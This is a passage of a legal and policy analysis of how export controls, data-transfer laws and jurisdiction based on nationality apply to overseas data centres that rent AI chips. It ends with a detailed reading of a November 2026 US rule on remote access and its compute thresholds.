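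China proposed its own export controls on AI technology on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access to the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

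The exemption for websites would make little difference to a developer with enough chips in China, because Malaysia is close enough that chatbot users there would not notice the delay. But Chinese developers have been renting foreign chips because they cannot buy enough good ones at home. A developer that wanted to serve Southeast Asian customers from a rented Malaysian site would have to copy its model there, and would need China's permission if the model was restricted. China could therefore block the model even if the Malaysian data centre accepted the developer as a customer.

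Training abroad is harder to classify. If a Chinese company trains a model from scratch in Malaysia, the finished weights have never been in China, so China has no file to stop at the border. Engineers would normally have brought training code and methods from China, which a final list might treat as exports. The company would also have to consider whether bringing the weights into China and later sending them abroad counts as a new export.

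### Data laws as a check on datasets

Lawmakers have not required anyone to certify a training dataset before it enters a data centre. Laws on personal data and national security have a similar effect for some data by restricting where the holder may send it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows personal data to leave the EU only for places or companies that offer adequate protection, or under safeguards such as standard contracts. China requires a government security assessment before a company sends abroad "important data", or sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year. This requirement applies whether the data travels on a hard drive or over a cable, so it would have covered the four engineers who flew to Malaysia if their spreadsheets had held such records.

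*DOJ Regulation to Protect Americans' Personal Data Takes Effect* (Baker, Palmieri and Bryant, 2025) describes a newer US rule aimed at particular foreign countries. The rule restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or people and companies with specified ties to them, access to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. A foreign company counts as tied to one of these countries if that country, or companies based there, own at least half of it. The Justice Department finished the rule, which carries out Biden's Executive Order 14117, in late December 2024, and it became enforceable in April 2025, under Trump.

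Suppose an American hospital group wants to train a diagnostic model on the health records of 50,000 patients and is looking for chips in Malaysia. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, so the collection is large enough. What happens next depends on who owns the data centre:

1. If the operator is the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company, the rule does not stand in the way, and the hospital has only ordinary health privacy law to consider.
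2. If a Chinese company owns 60% of the operator, the hospital may rent the chips only if it follows federal security requirements. Those are meant to stop the operator from reading the records in a usable form.
3. If the dataset also contains the genomes of more than 100 patients, the hospital may not give a Chinese-owned operator access to it on any terms.

In the second case, the hospital can encrypt the records in storage and on the way to Malaysia, but not while an ordinary chip is computing on them. It would have to either remove whatever identifies the patients or use confidential computing and trust that the operator had not tampered with the hardware in its own building. Many hospitals would probably choose another site.

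The rule also limits what data the Singapore firm in the hypothetical case could bring to the Malaysian site. Because the firm has a Chinese owner, it is a restricted buyer, so an American data broker could not sell it the hospital's records, wherever it planned to train. The site's operator would have no part in blocking the sale and might never hear of it.

These laws check the holder of the data, who is usually easy to find and has something to lose, but they cover only a small part of what goes into AI models. The American rule excludes information that is lawfully public, and most of the text used to train a chatbot comes from public web pages. The laws also do little once a dataset has left, because an operator that receives a disk has no duty under them to ask whether its owner was allowed to send it.

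### Why the operator's duties stalled

By October 2026, binding law was firmer on checks of datasets than on checks of customers or models, though it covered only certain kinds of data. India required identity checks on customers, as did Norway in a limited form, and the terms of American chip licences extended them to other data centres. China's interim registration duty was the only general control on models in force.

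The change of president only partly explains what became of these rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and dropped the Diffusion Rule, which ended the training reports, the chip quotas and the control on model weights. But he kept the Justice Department's data rule, which also dates from the Biden years. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in his first term, and they had already stalled once under Biden.

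Doubts about legal authority do not explain it well either, since the data rule relies on the same law as both cloud orders and still took effect. That law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, dates from the 1970s and lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Allison and Triolo warned that overusing it could provoke a court challenge and weaken American sanctions, which also rest on it.

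The more important difference is that the data rule tells companies what they may do with information they already hold, while the cloud proposal would have made Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms investigate their customers for the government, at their own expense. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* describes the opposition. In comments to Commerce in 2021, companies expected substantial costs, feared that customers would go to foreign competitors, and doubted that the checks would catch hackers who knew how to fake an identity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of keeping malicious foreigners out but predicted that the proposed measures would not work.

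That last objection is strong against the check on hackers and much weaker against the check on AI training. A hacker can rent one server under a stolen name, but a company that rents tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate, pay hundreds of millions of dollars and stay for weeks, all of which leaves evidence. Commerce put both checks in one rule, which burdened the cheap and promising check on AI training with the expense of the check on hackers. A separate rule for very large customers would have affected few companies and drawn less opposition, although it would have missed the Southeast Asian cases.

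Foreign governments also had reasons to object. Allison and Triolo report that French experts advising President Emmanuel Macron warned that the American plan endangered privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance in AI. Under the plan, Washington would have learned when allies' companies trained a large model, and could have ordered American providers to cut those companies off. Like Heim and colleagues, Allison and Triolo wanted the reports to go to the customer's own government, but they proposed that the developer file them and that American cloud companies only confirm the filing. Their proposal would have taken years of diplomacy and still left open what to do about customers from China, the country that most worried the officials writing the American rules.

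## When does the nationality principle let a state reach a data centre abroad?

Commerce's 2024 draft covered the foreign branches of American cloud companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. That choice avoided repeating a 1982 dispute with European allies, which the United States mostly lost. Nearly all lawyers accept that a state may regulate its own companies when they work abroad, but they disagree about which companies are its own. The hypothetical Malaysian site raises that question because an American group runs it through a Malaysian company.

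### The principle and two old cases

Section 410 of the Restatement (Fourth) lets a state make law for the "conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory" (reproduced in *United States v. Walczak*, part of an H2O open legal casebook). Lawyers also call this the active personality principle because it depends on the nationality of the person who acts, as ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) explains. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in Paris, ignored orders to come home and testify in a criminal trial. A court in Washington fined him $60,000, to be taken from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1932 because American citizens keep their duties to the country wherever they live.

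The court could fine Blackmer, but it could not send officers to Paris to fetch him. The leading case on that limit is the *Lotus*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided for Turkey. The Permanent Court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own laws and courts to events elsewhere unless a particular rule forbids it.

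Later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now expect a state to show a positive ground, such as nationality, before it regulates conduct abroad. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, says the Restatement (Fourth) sums up these grounds as a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further. The rule that a state may not enforce its law abroad has held up better.

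Blackmer was plainly American, but a company's nationality is harder to establish. The usual authority is *Barcelona Traction*, a 1970 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Barcelona Traction was a holding company registered in Toronto whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain, arguing that most of the shareholders were Belgian. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, because the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. On that test, the Malaysian subsidiary is Malaysian, even though an American company owns all its shares.

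The judgment does not quite settle who may regulate a company, because the judges only had to decide which state could bring a claim on its behalf. A state could accept that Malaysia protects the subsidiary and still claim some authority over it through its owner. States also look to a company's seat or to who controls it when deciding its nationality, and *Corporate National Identity*, a recent paper, argues that governments and markets increasingly dispute what that nationality is.

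### Branches and subsidiaries

A branch is an office or site of a company and has no separate legal existence. If the American company ran the Malaysian data centre as a branch, it would sign the contracts, employ the staff and owe the debts itself. A US order to the company would bind the branch directly, although Malaysian law would also apply there.

A subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own directors, assets and duties under the law of the country that registered it, and its parent's creditors normally cannot seize its servers. Companies choose this structure partly to keep their liabilities separate, which makes it awkward for the parent's home government to claim that the two companies are one.

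That claim has some support, because a group often behaves as a single business. Institut de Droit International's *Session de Milan* (1993), a report by a long-established body of international lawyers, distinguishes a "corporate entity theory" from a "corporate enterprise theory" and treats orders to parent companies about foreign subsidiaries as a main issue. Under the entity theory, each company answers only to the states it has its own ties with, while under the enterprise theory, whoever directs the group from headquarters is responsible for all of it. The entity theory better describes how companies sign contracts and go bankrupt, but the enterprise theory is closer to how a cloud company works, since engineers at headquarters may run the same software in every country.

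The American Law Institute, a lawyers' organisation, sought a middle way in its 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. Section 402 listed nationality as a ground for jurisdiction but made it subject to a test of reasonableness. Section 414 allowed a state to regulate foreign branches for limited purposes, but ordinarily not to regulate a foreign-registered company merely because the state's nationals owned it. In exceptional cases a state could still do so if the rule was essential to a major national interest and would fail unless it also covered foreign subsidiaries. Whether the rule conflicted with the host state's law also counted. The section set a heavier burden for an order addressed to the subsidiary than for one addressed to the parent.

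By these standards, an entry check for very large AI training runs is fairly easy to defend. Customers could easily avoid a check that applied only to data centres in the United States, and Malaysia has no law against identifying customers. A ban on all Chinese customers would be harder to defend, because Malaysia lets its data centres decide whether to accept them.

Ryngaert explains that the Restatement (Fourth) no longer treats the reasonableness test as a rule of international law, on the view that states do not weigh interests case by case in practice. The test remains a way for American judges to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that customary law contains no such rule, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the prohibition on abusing a right could serve a similar purpose.

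### The Soviet pipeline

In the early 1980s Western European companies were helping to build a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to their countries. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blocked American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled and to those that made equipment under American licences. Three days earlier, in an employment discrimination case, the Supreme Court had held that a subsidiary of the Japanese trading company Sumitomo was American because it was incorporated in New York.

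European governments protested at once. In August the European Community sent Washington a legal commentary that relied on *Barcelona Traction* to argue that the subsidiaries were European. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors for the pipeline. Dresser France complied, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology.

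The dispute reached a Dutch court over a much smaller sale. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union (Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*). Sensor then refused to deliver, citing the embargo. The buyer sued in the District Court in The Hague, which ruled on 17 September 1982.

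Dutch law governed the contract, but the court still asked whether it should take account of the American ban. It considered and rejected three grounds for the ban, which the headnote of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992) also lists.

- **Nationality.** Dutch law had created Sensor, which had its seat in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries also assigned a company's nationality by the law under which it was formed. Sensor was therefore Dutch, whoever owned it.
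- **Protection of the state.** The embargo was meant to express disapproval of Soviet policy. The court did not think that foreign policy of this kind was the sort of vital interest, like security, that the principle protects.
- **Effects.** A Dutch company's sale of goods from outside the United States to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect on American soil.

The court ordered Sensor to deliver, but left open the possibility that it would have ruled differently if Americans had set up the Dutch company to evade the embargo.

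The ruling carries limited weight because a court of first instance made it in urgent proceedings, though the European Community had taken the same position. Reagan lifted the extended ban that November. But US sanctions on Cuba and Iran still cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. Under the Iran sanctions, the penalty for a subsidiary's breach falls on the American parent.

A Malaysian judge who followed the Dutch reasoning would treat the data centre subsidiary as Malaysian. The other two grounds would be stronger than in 1982. US rules on AI chips target weapons and military intelligence, which are closer to a state's own security than the 1982 aim of showing disapproval of events in Poland. An American company could also have set up a Malaysian subsidiary mainly to serve customers it was not allowed to serve itself, although most operators register locally for ordinary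 business reasons.

According to Ryngaert, US courts, by contrast, presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly meant otherwise, and try to read it so that it does not conflict with international law. If the wording makes that impossible, they must apply the law even if it breaches international law. The same order can therefore bind the subsidiary's parent in an American court but have no legal force in a Malaysian one.

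### From an order in Washington to a server in Malaysia

Suppose Congress required every American company to make sure that the data centres it controls check who owns a customer before admitting that customer for a very large training run. The order would have to pass through three links to have an effect in Malaysia.

The order is addressed to the parent, a company formed under American law. The United States can therefore regulate the parent based on its nationality and fine it at home, as it fined Blackmer. The parent's executives also make their decisions in the United States, so the territorial principle covers much of what they do. The link to the parent is the firmest, and hardly anyone disputes it.

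Next, the parent has to pass the order on to its subsidiary. If it owns all the shares, it can replace the subsidiary's directors, write the check into the group's policies and refuse money for new chips until the check is in place. But the directors owe their duties to the Malaysian company, and any local partner with a minority stake may object. French courts dealt with this problem in 1965, after the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from completing an order for trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and fill the order, so the American parent lost control of the business even though it had tried to obey the Treasury.

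Finally, someone at the site has to ask the Singapore firm for its ownership papers and refuse it if they are missing. Malaysian law governs this step, including the staff and the contract with the customer. Malaysia could forbid the check or require the operator to honour the contract, but its law does neither in this case. Orders to hand over data held abroad involve the same three links, but governments have disputed such orders far more.

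Cloud computing can give the United States a more direct way to control who uses a data centre abroad. If the group manages all its accounts from software in the United States, an American employee can refuse a Malaysian customer without anyone in Malaysia having to act. The customer may also have signed its contract with the American parent, while the subsidiary only houses and repairs the machines. In either case the United States is regulating an American company's own conduct, so it has little need to claim that the subsidiary is American.

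A joint venture makes a home state's control over a data centre abroad less direct. If an American company held 40% of the shares in a Malaysian data centre business, with no right to appoint the management, it could not guarantee that the business would carry out know-your-customer checks. The United States could still require the company to vote for the checks, or to sell its stake if it lost the vote.

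### The operator, the customer and the chip

American rules on AI computing rely on the operator's nationality, the location of the customer's headquarters and the chips' origin. Only rules based on the operator's nationality apply the nationality principle.

| Link | What ties the site to the United States | How far international lawyers accept it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's nationality | The parent's American registration | Widely for American companies and their branches; disputed for foreign-registered subsidiaries | The American group sells the site to a local company |
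| Customer's headquarters | Nothing by itself; it shows that a Chinese company controls the customer | Disputed as a ground for regulating a foreigner directly; relies on effects or the protection of the state | The customer changes or hides its owners |
| Chips' US origin | American technology in the chips' design or manufacture | Disputed since at least 1982, though many companies obey | The site uses chips made without American technology |

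A headquarters test can cover companies that are registered elsewhere. ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and belongs mostly to international institutional investors, but its Chinese founder has voting control, according to *Corporate National Identity* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A rule that applied only to companies registered in China would miss its parent company. Courts looked past registration as early as 1916, when British judges held that a company registered in England could count as an enemy because Germans controlled it.

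Since 2023 BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement applies wherever the company is located (Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026)), so it covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company.

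Under these rules, the location of a customer's headquarters determines whether others may supply it. BIS regulates the exporter, or whoever holds the chips, rather than the Chinese company, so it still needs a basis for authority over the exporter or holder. The United States could not rely on nationality to regulate the Singapore firm directly, because the firm has no American owner or registration. It would have to show substantial harm in the United States or a threat to US security.

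In competition law, courts have accepted harm at home as a ground for applying their law to foreign companies. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, the European Court of Justice applied the Community's competition rules to foreign producers that had fixed prices for European buyers, and declined to relax the rules out of regard for other states. In *Hartford Fire*, in 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers, as Ryngaert describes. Both cases involved buyers at home who had allegedly been harmed. A model still in training has not harmed anyone, so a rule against training it would rest on a prediction of harm.

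The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips through the foreign direct product rules, which apply export controls to goods made entirely abroad using American technology, software or equipment. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules. An H100 made in Taiwan to an American company's design could travel to Malaysia without passing through the United States, and American law would still require a licence for some buyers. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a commentary by export lawyers, describes even the basic version as "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". BIS kept the worldwide scope of the version that covers advanced chips when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

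In 1982 the European Community objected to American export controls on the grounds that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law lets a state regulate whoever holds them abroad. That objection still applies. The usual American replies are that buyers accept the export conditions when they buy, and that weapons and intelligence are matters of national security. The first reply is stronger for the original buyer, who signed an agreement, than for a company that later rents or resells the chips. In October 2025 China announced controls of a similar design on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths or technology. American officials protested against these controls, which China suspended a month after announcing them.

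Each of these links in the Malaysian case depends on a different fact. If a Malaysian company bought the site, the United States would lose its claim through the operator but keep its claim through the chips. If the customer's Chinese owner sold it to a Singaporean one, the operator would still be American, but the licence rules based on headquarters would no longer single out the customer. If the site switched to Chinese chips, the main remaining claim would be through the operator. Even then BIS might object to the chips. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS advised in May 2025 that some advanced Chinese chips had probably required an American licence when they were designed or produced, and that anyone who used them without authorisation risked a penalty.

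Richardson and colleagues see operators as a complement to chip controls because operators can regulate hardware that is already abroad. But a state's claim over the chips also continues after export, at least on the American view, and it covers many more data centres. The better argument for using operators is legal. When the operator is a branch, or the parent itself supplies the service, its home state can act without asking other countries to accept that American law still applies to a chip abroad. The November 2026 rule relies mainly on the chips and the customer's headquarters, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for data centres run by US-headquartered companies.

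### What Americans may not "support"

The clearest existing use of the nationality principle for AI is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. Most of the EAR regulates these items, but some provisions cover certain activities of "U.S. persons" wherever they are (Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*).

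The main provision is section 744.6. In the text in force in August 2026, which eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* sets out, no US person may without a licence support:

- the making, maintenance or operation of nuclear explosives or missiles in or by certain countries;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or factories for the ingredients of chemical weapons outside a group of partner countries;
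- military intelligence in or for Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under heavier sanctions, such as Iran.

The definition of support is very wide, so a person can break the rule without exporting anything. It includes moving goods between foreign countries, even goods with no American content, and carrying out any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of the listed purposes. Financing, servicing and negotiating all count. BIS has advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, a position that Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces back to 2009, but this advice does not exempt Americans from the limit on services.

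The definition of a US person covers American citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees, wherever they live; companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches; and anyone physically in the United States. It does not cover foreign-registered subsidiaries, so section 744.6 draws the same line as the Dutch court.

| Party in the Malaysian case | US person? | Consequence under section 744.6 |
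|---|---|---|
| American parent | Yes | May not fund, negotiate, approve or service a contract that it knows may assist a listed purpose |
| Malaysian subsidiary | No | The section does not bind it, though the rules on its chips may |
| American engineer on the subsidiary's staff | Yes | Must refuse such work, whoever the employer is |
| Malaysian engineer | Only while in the United States | Could lawfully do the same work in Malaysia, but not during a training course in Texas |
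| Singapore firm and its Chinese owner | No | The section does not bind them |

Control over individuals can have quick results. In October 2022 BIS, acting under the same section, required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. BIS later exempted individual Americans who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. The exemption applies only to the limits on chip factories, not to those on weapons or military intelligence.

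### Training AI models for Chinese companies

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, BIS applied these limits to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It declared that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It then described three activities that might need a licence:

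1. Someone exports advanced chips to a cloud company, knowing that the company will use them to train AI models for a party with headquarters in one of those places.
2. Someone who already has the chips changes their use or user to that kind of training.
3. A US person provides any support or service, knowing that it may assist that kind of training.

Only the last rests on nationality. The other two rest on American control of the chips, and BIS could apply them to a wholly Malaysian operator.

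The statement's reach depends on what an American has to know. BIS's introduction to the list refers to knowledge that the model will serve weapons or military intelligence, but the list itself mentions only knowledge that the training is for a company from a D:5 country or Macau. On a narrow reading, the American parent in the Malaysian case needs a licence only if it has reason to think that the Chinese developer's model will serve one of those purposes. On a broad reading, BIS has put everyone on notice that such training is dangerous, so knowing who the customer is may be enough. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) advised that the documents, though not regulations, gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a licence requirement.

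The narrow reading fits the regulation better. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but BIS wrote only that access to the chips has the "potential" to help. Few people would think it highly probable that a shopping assistant will be used to design missiles. BIS also left AI training out of the text of section 744.6, although it had included chip factories. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists from the November 2026 rule adds AI training. In autumn 2025, months after the statement, lawyers still considered INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta legal. The country lists also differ. Lebanon is in Country Group D:5 but is not listed in the section's clause on military intelligence, so an American helping a Lebanese developer would breach the section only if the model was for weapons.

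A cautious company might still follow the broad reading, because the penalties are severe. A criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of about $300,000, which rises with inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If the Singapore firm's contract were worth $50 million, the American parent could owe $100 million. When a licence application involves military intelligence, BIS presumes it will refuse.

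The Malaysian subsidiary might try to avoid the problem by giving the Singapore firm's account to staff who are not US persons. That would protect its American engineers if they took no part. The parent would find it harder to stay out, since it pays for the chips, approves large contracts and may run the software that admits customers. A subsidiary with its own bank loan, local management and separate systems could be nearly independent, but it would be much less useful to an American cloud company.

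BIS can also act against parties that it has no power to regulate. In its statement, BIS warns that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence on behalf of D:5 parties, even if the companies have broken no American rule. The listing restricts what others may send to the company, so the United States does not need to claim the company as a national. If a Malaysian operator lost access to new American chips in this way, a court ruling that it was Malaysian would be of little practical help.

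## What does the United States rule of November 2026 demand of data centres abroad?

Since 19 November 2026, any company that runs a data centre outside the United States, whatever its nationality, has needed an American licence to rent Chinese customers the equivalent of more than about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement comes from the BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Before the rule took effect, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, but lawyers generally thought they could rent them in nearby countries, as INF Tech did in Jakarta.

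BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes that unusual remark as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

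### Which rentals need a licence

The main provision is a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24. Someone needs a licence to send chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if all of the following hold:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
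- That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
- The person sending or transferring the goods knows this.

Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary in the hypothetical case rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore firm. The firm's headquarters are in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is a Chinese developer, so the chips count towards the threshold, and their total of about 15.8 million TPP exceeds it. The subsidiary needs a licence to use the chips this way, and anyone who knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send more chips to the site. Under the wording quoted in National Law Review, this second requirement depends on whether the data centre "is providing or will provide" the access, so even chips meant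 for a German carmaker in the next hall would need a licence. One large Chinese customer could therefore delay every later delivery, which gives an operator a good reason to turn the customer away even if BIS might have approved the rental.

BIS will review applications case by case. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS still applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to companies based in China, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting these chips than of buying them.

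According to WilmerHale, the threshold applies to all covered customers together. Ten Chinese companies that each rent 80 H100s from one data centre would exceed it, although none has a large cluster. BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. The links can be purely digital. An operator with twenty sites, each renting 40 H100s to Chinese customers, could be over the threshold if it runs them as one cloud, as large cloud companies often do. Morrison Foerster advises such operators to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

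Law firms differ on which customers the rule covers. Most describe a headquarters test, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that people or entities in the listed countries own or control. The difference matters when a Chinese founder moves a company's headquarters to Singapore but keeps control of it. Under the rule's third note, data centres are to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control", and BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight reads the note as extending the concept of an ultimate parent to include control. The quoted phrase sets no minimum stake, unlike the 2024 draft on cloud customers, which set 25%, so an operator that finds a small Chinese shareholder has to judge whether the holding counts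 as ownership or control.

A customer with no Chinese owners can also trigger the rule. BIS's introduction extends it to customers that train AI models for a covered company, take part in such training or provide the company with models. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 chips to build a model for a Shanghai retailer would therefore trigger it. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the retailer only subscribes to the start-up's chatbot over the internet. If that counts as providing a model, many AI companies that rent chips abroad will have to know where their business users come from.

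Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, so a Chinese company can rent it without anyone needing a licence under this section. Because BIS never finished its 2024 draft, a Malaysian operator now has to examine its customers' owners more closely than many operators in the United States do.

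### How much computing 12 million TPP is

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of each operation, so a chip's TPP is about the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. National Law Review calculated how much hardware exceeds the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
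| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The H200's faster memory lets it answer users' questions more quickly than the H100, but the two chips count the same because TPP doesn't measure memory.

A capacity of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers (12 million trillion divided by 16). Chips with that capacity would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year of non-stop work at full speed, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ at the 40% utilisation that Heim and Egan assumed. At that utilisation, a customer at the threshold would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶.

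The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A Chinese developer could therefore stay just under the American threshold and still train a model with as much compute as GPT-4 in a little over two years. The model would probably be better than GPT-4, because developers now get more from the same compute, but the leading developers would be far ahead by then.

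WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much every year without using any of its country's allowance. The warning signs that BIS published in May 2025 concerned data centres with at least 10 megawatts of servers, while 95 eight-chip H100 servers draw less than one megawatt. The low threshold lets BIS catch arrangements of the kind that Egan and Heim's scheme would have missed. INF Tech's 32 racks are almost seven times the threshold, and the 300 servers in the hard-drive case would be about three times the threshold if they held H100s.

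TPP measures speed, though, and the rule limits how much a data centre provides at once, apparently however long the rental lasts. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit but performs perhaps 7 × 10²² operations, while one that rents 700 for five years stays under it and performs more than 4 × 10²⁵. Egan and Heim would have counted the total a customer used over time, which is a better guide to the model it could train. But an operator can count rented chips at any moment without having to guess how heavily they are used.

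The threshold also applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a customer may be able to stay under it by spreading work across operators. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁵ operations a year with no single operator over the limit. This would suit experiments better than a single large training run. The rule's definition of linked sites seems to describe how operators connect their facilities, so a customer's own software running at ten unrelated companies may not link them. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding sites together as the main points for companies to raise in their comments.

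### What a chip seller has to find out

The seller sending the chips needs a licence only if they know, as the export rules broadly define knowledge, where the computing power will go. BIS now says that before claiming ignorance, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to hand it over. The checks must show whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

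A server maker in Taiwan that wants to sell to the Malaysian site would ask the subsidiary who its customers are and who owns them. The subsidiary could answer that the Singapore firm has a Chinese parent and rents 500 chips. If other Chinese-owned customers together rent fewer than 250 chips, the sale can go ahead without a licence under this section. If the subsidiary instead replies that its contracts forbid it to discuss customers, a common position in Malaysia, the seller should stop until it has an answer, because a sale without one would look like a knowing violation.

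The 2024 draft left out foreign subsidiaries, but section 744.24 puts pressure on every operator that wants more American chips, through the companies that sell the chips. BIS therefore does not need officials in Malaysia to get the checks done. In principle, the rule also avoids the enormous number of small accounts in the 2024 draft, because a handful of rented chips cannot take a data centre over the threshold by itself. However, an operator with thousands of small customers still has to know which customers to count together.

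However, sellers depend on the operator's honesty. In the hard-drive case, the data centre had suggested that its Chinese customer use a newly registered Malaysian company. Such an operator could also give the chip seller paperwork that appeared to be in order. The seller might then have a good defence even though the operator knowingly broke the rule. BIS has not prescribed a form or a list of documents, and sellers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "sufficient information".

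Anyone who sends covered chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that it will need permission to put them to a restricted use later. Katten describes this as a written notice that must also mention BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator that has received the notice will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the rule.

Katten expects the checks to also affect those who finance data centres. It advises lenders to include questions about customers in their contracts, to treat a breach of export rules as a possible default, and to consider mentioning the rule to investors who buy bonds backed by data centres. The firm also suggests that operators forbid resale to restricted companies and keep the right to audit, suspend or remove a customer. A bank may well enforce these terms more consistently than a distant regulator, because its loan is at risk.

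### Chips already in the building

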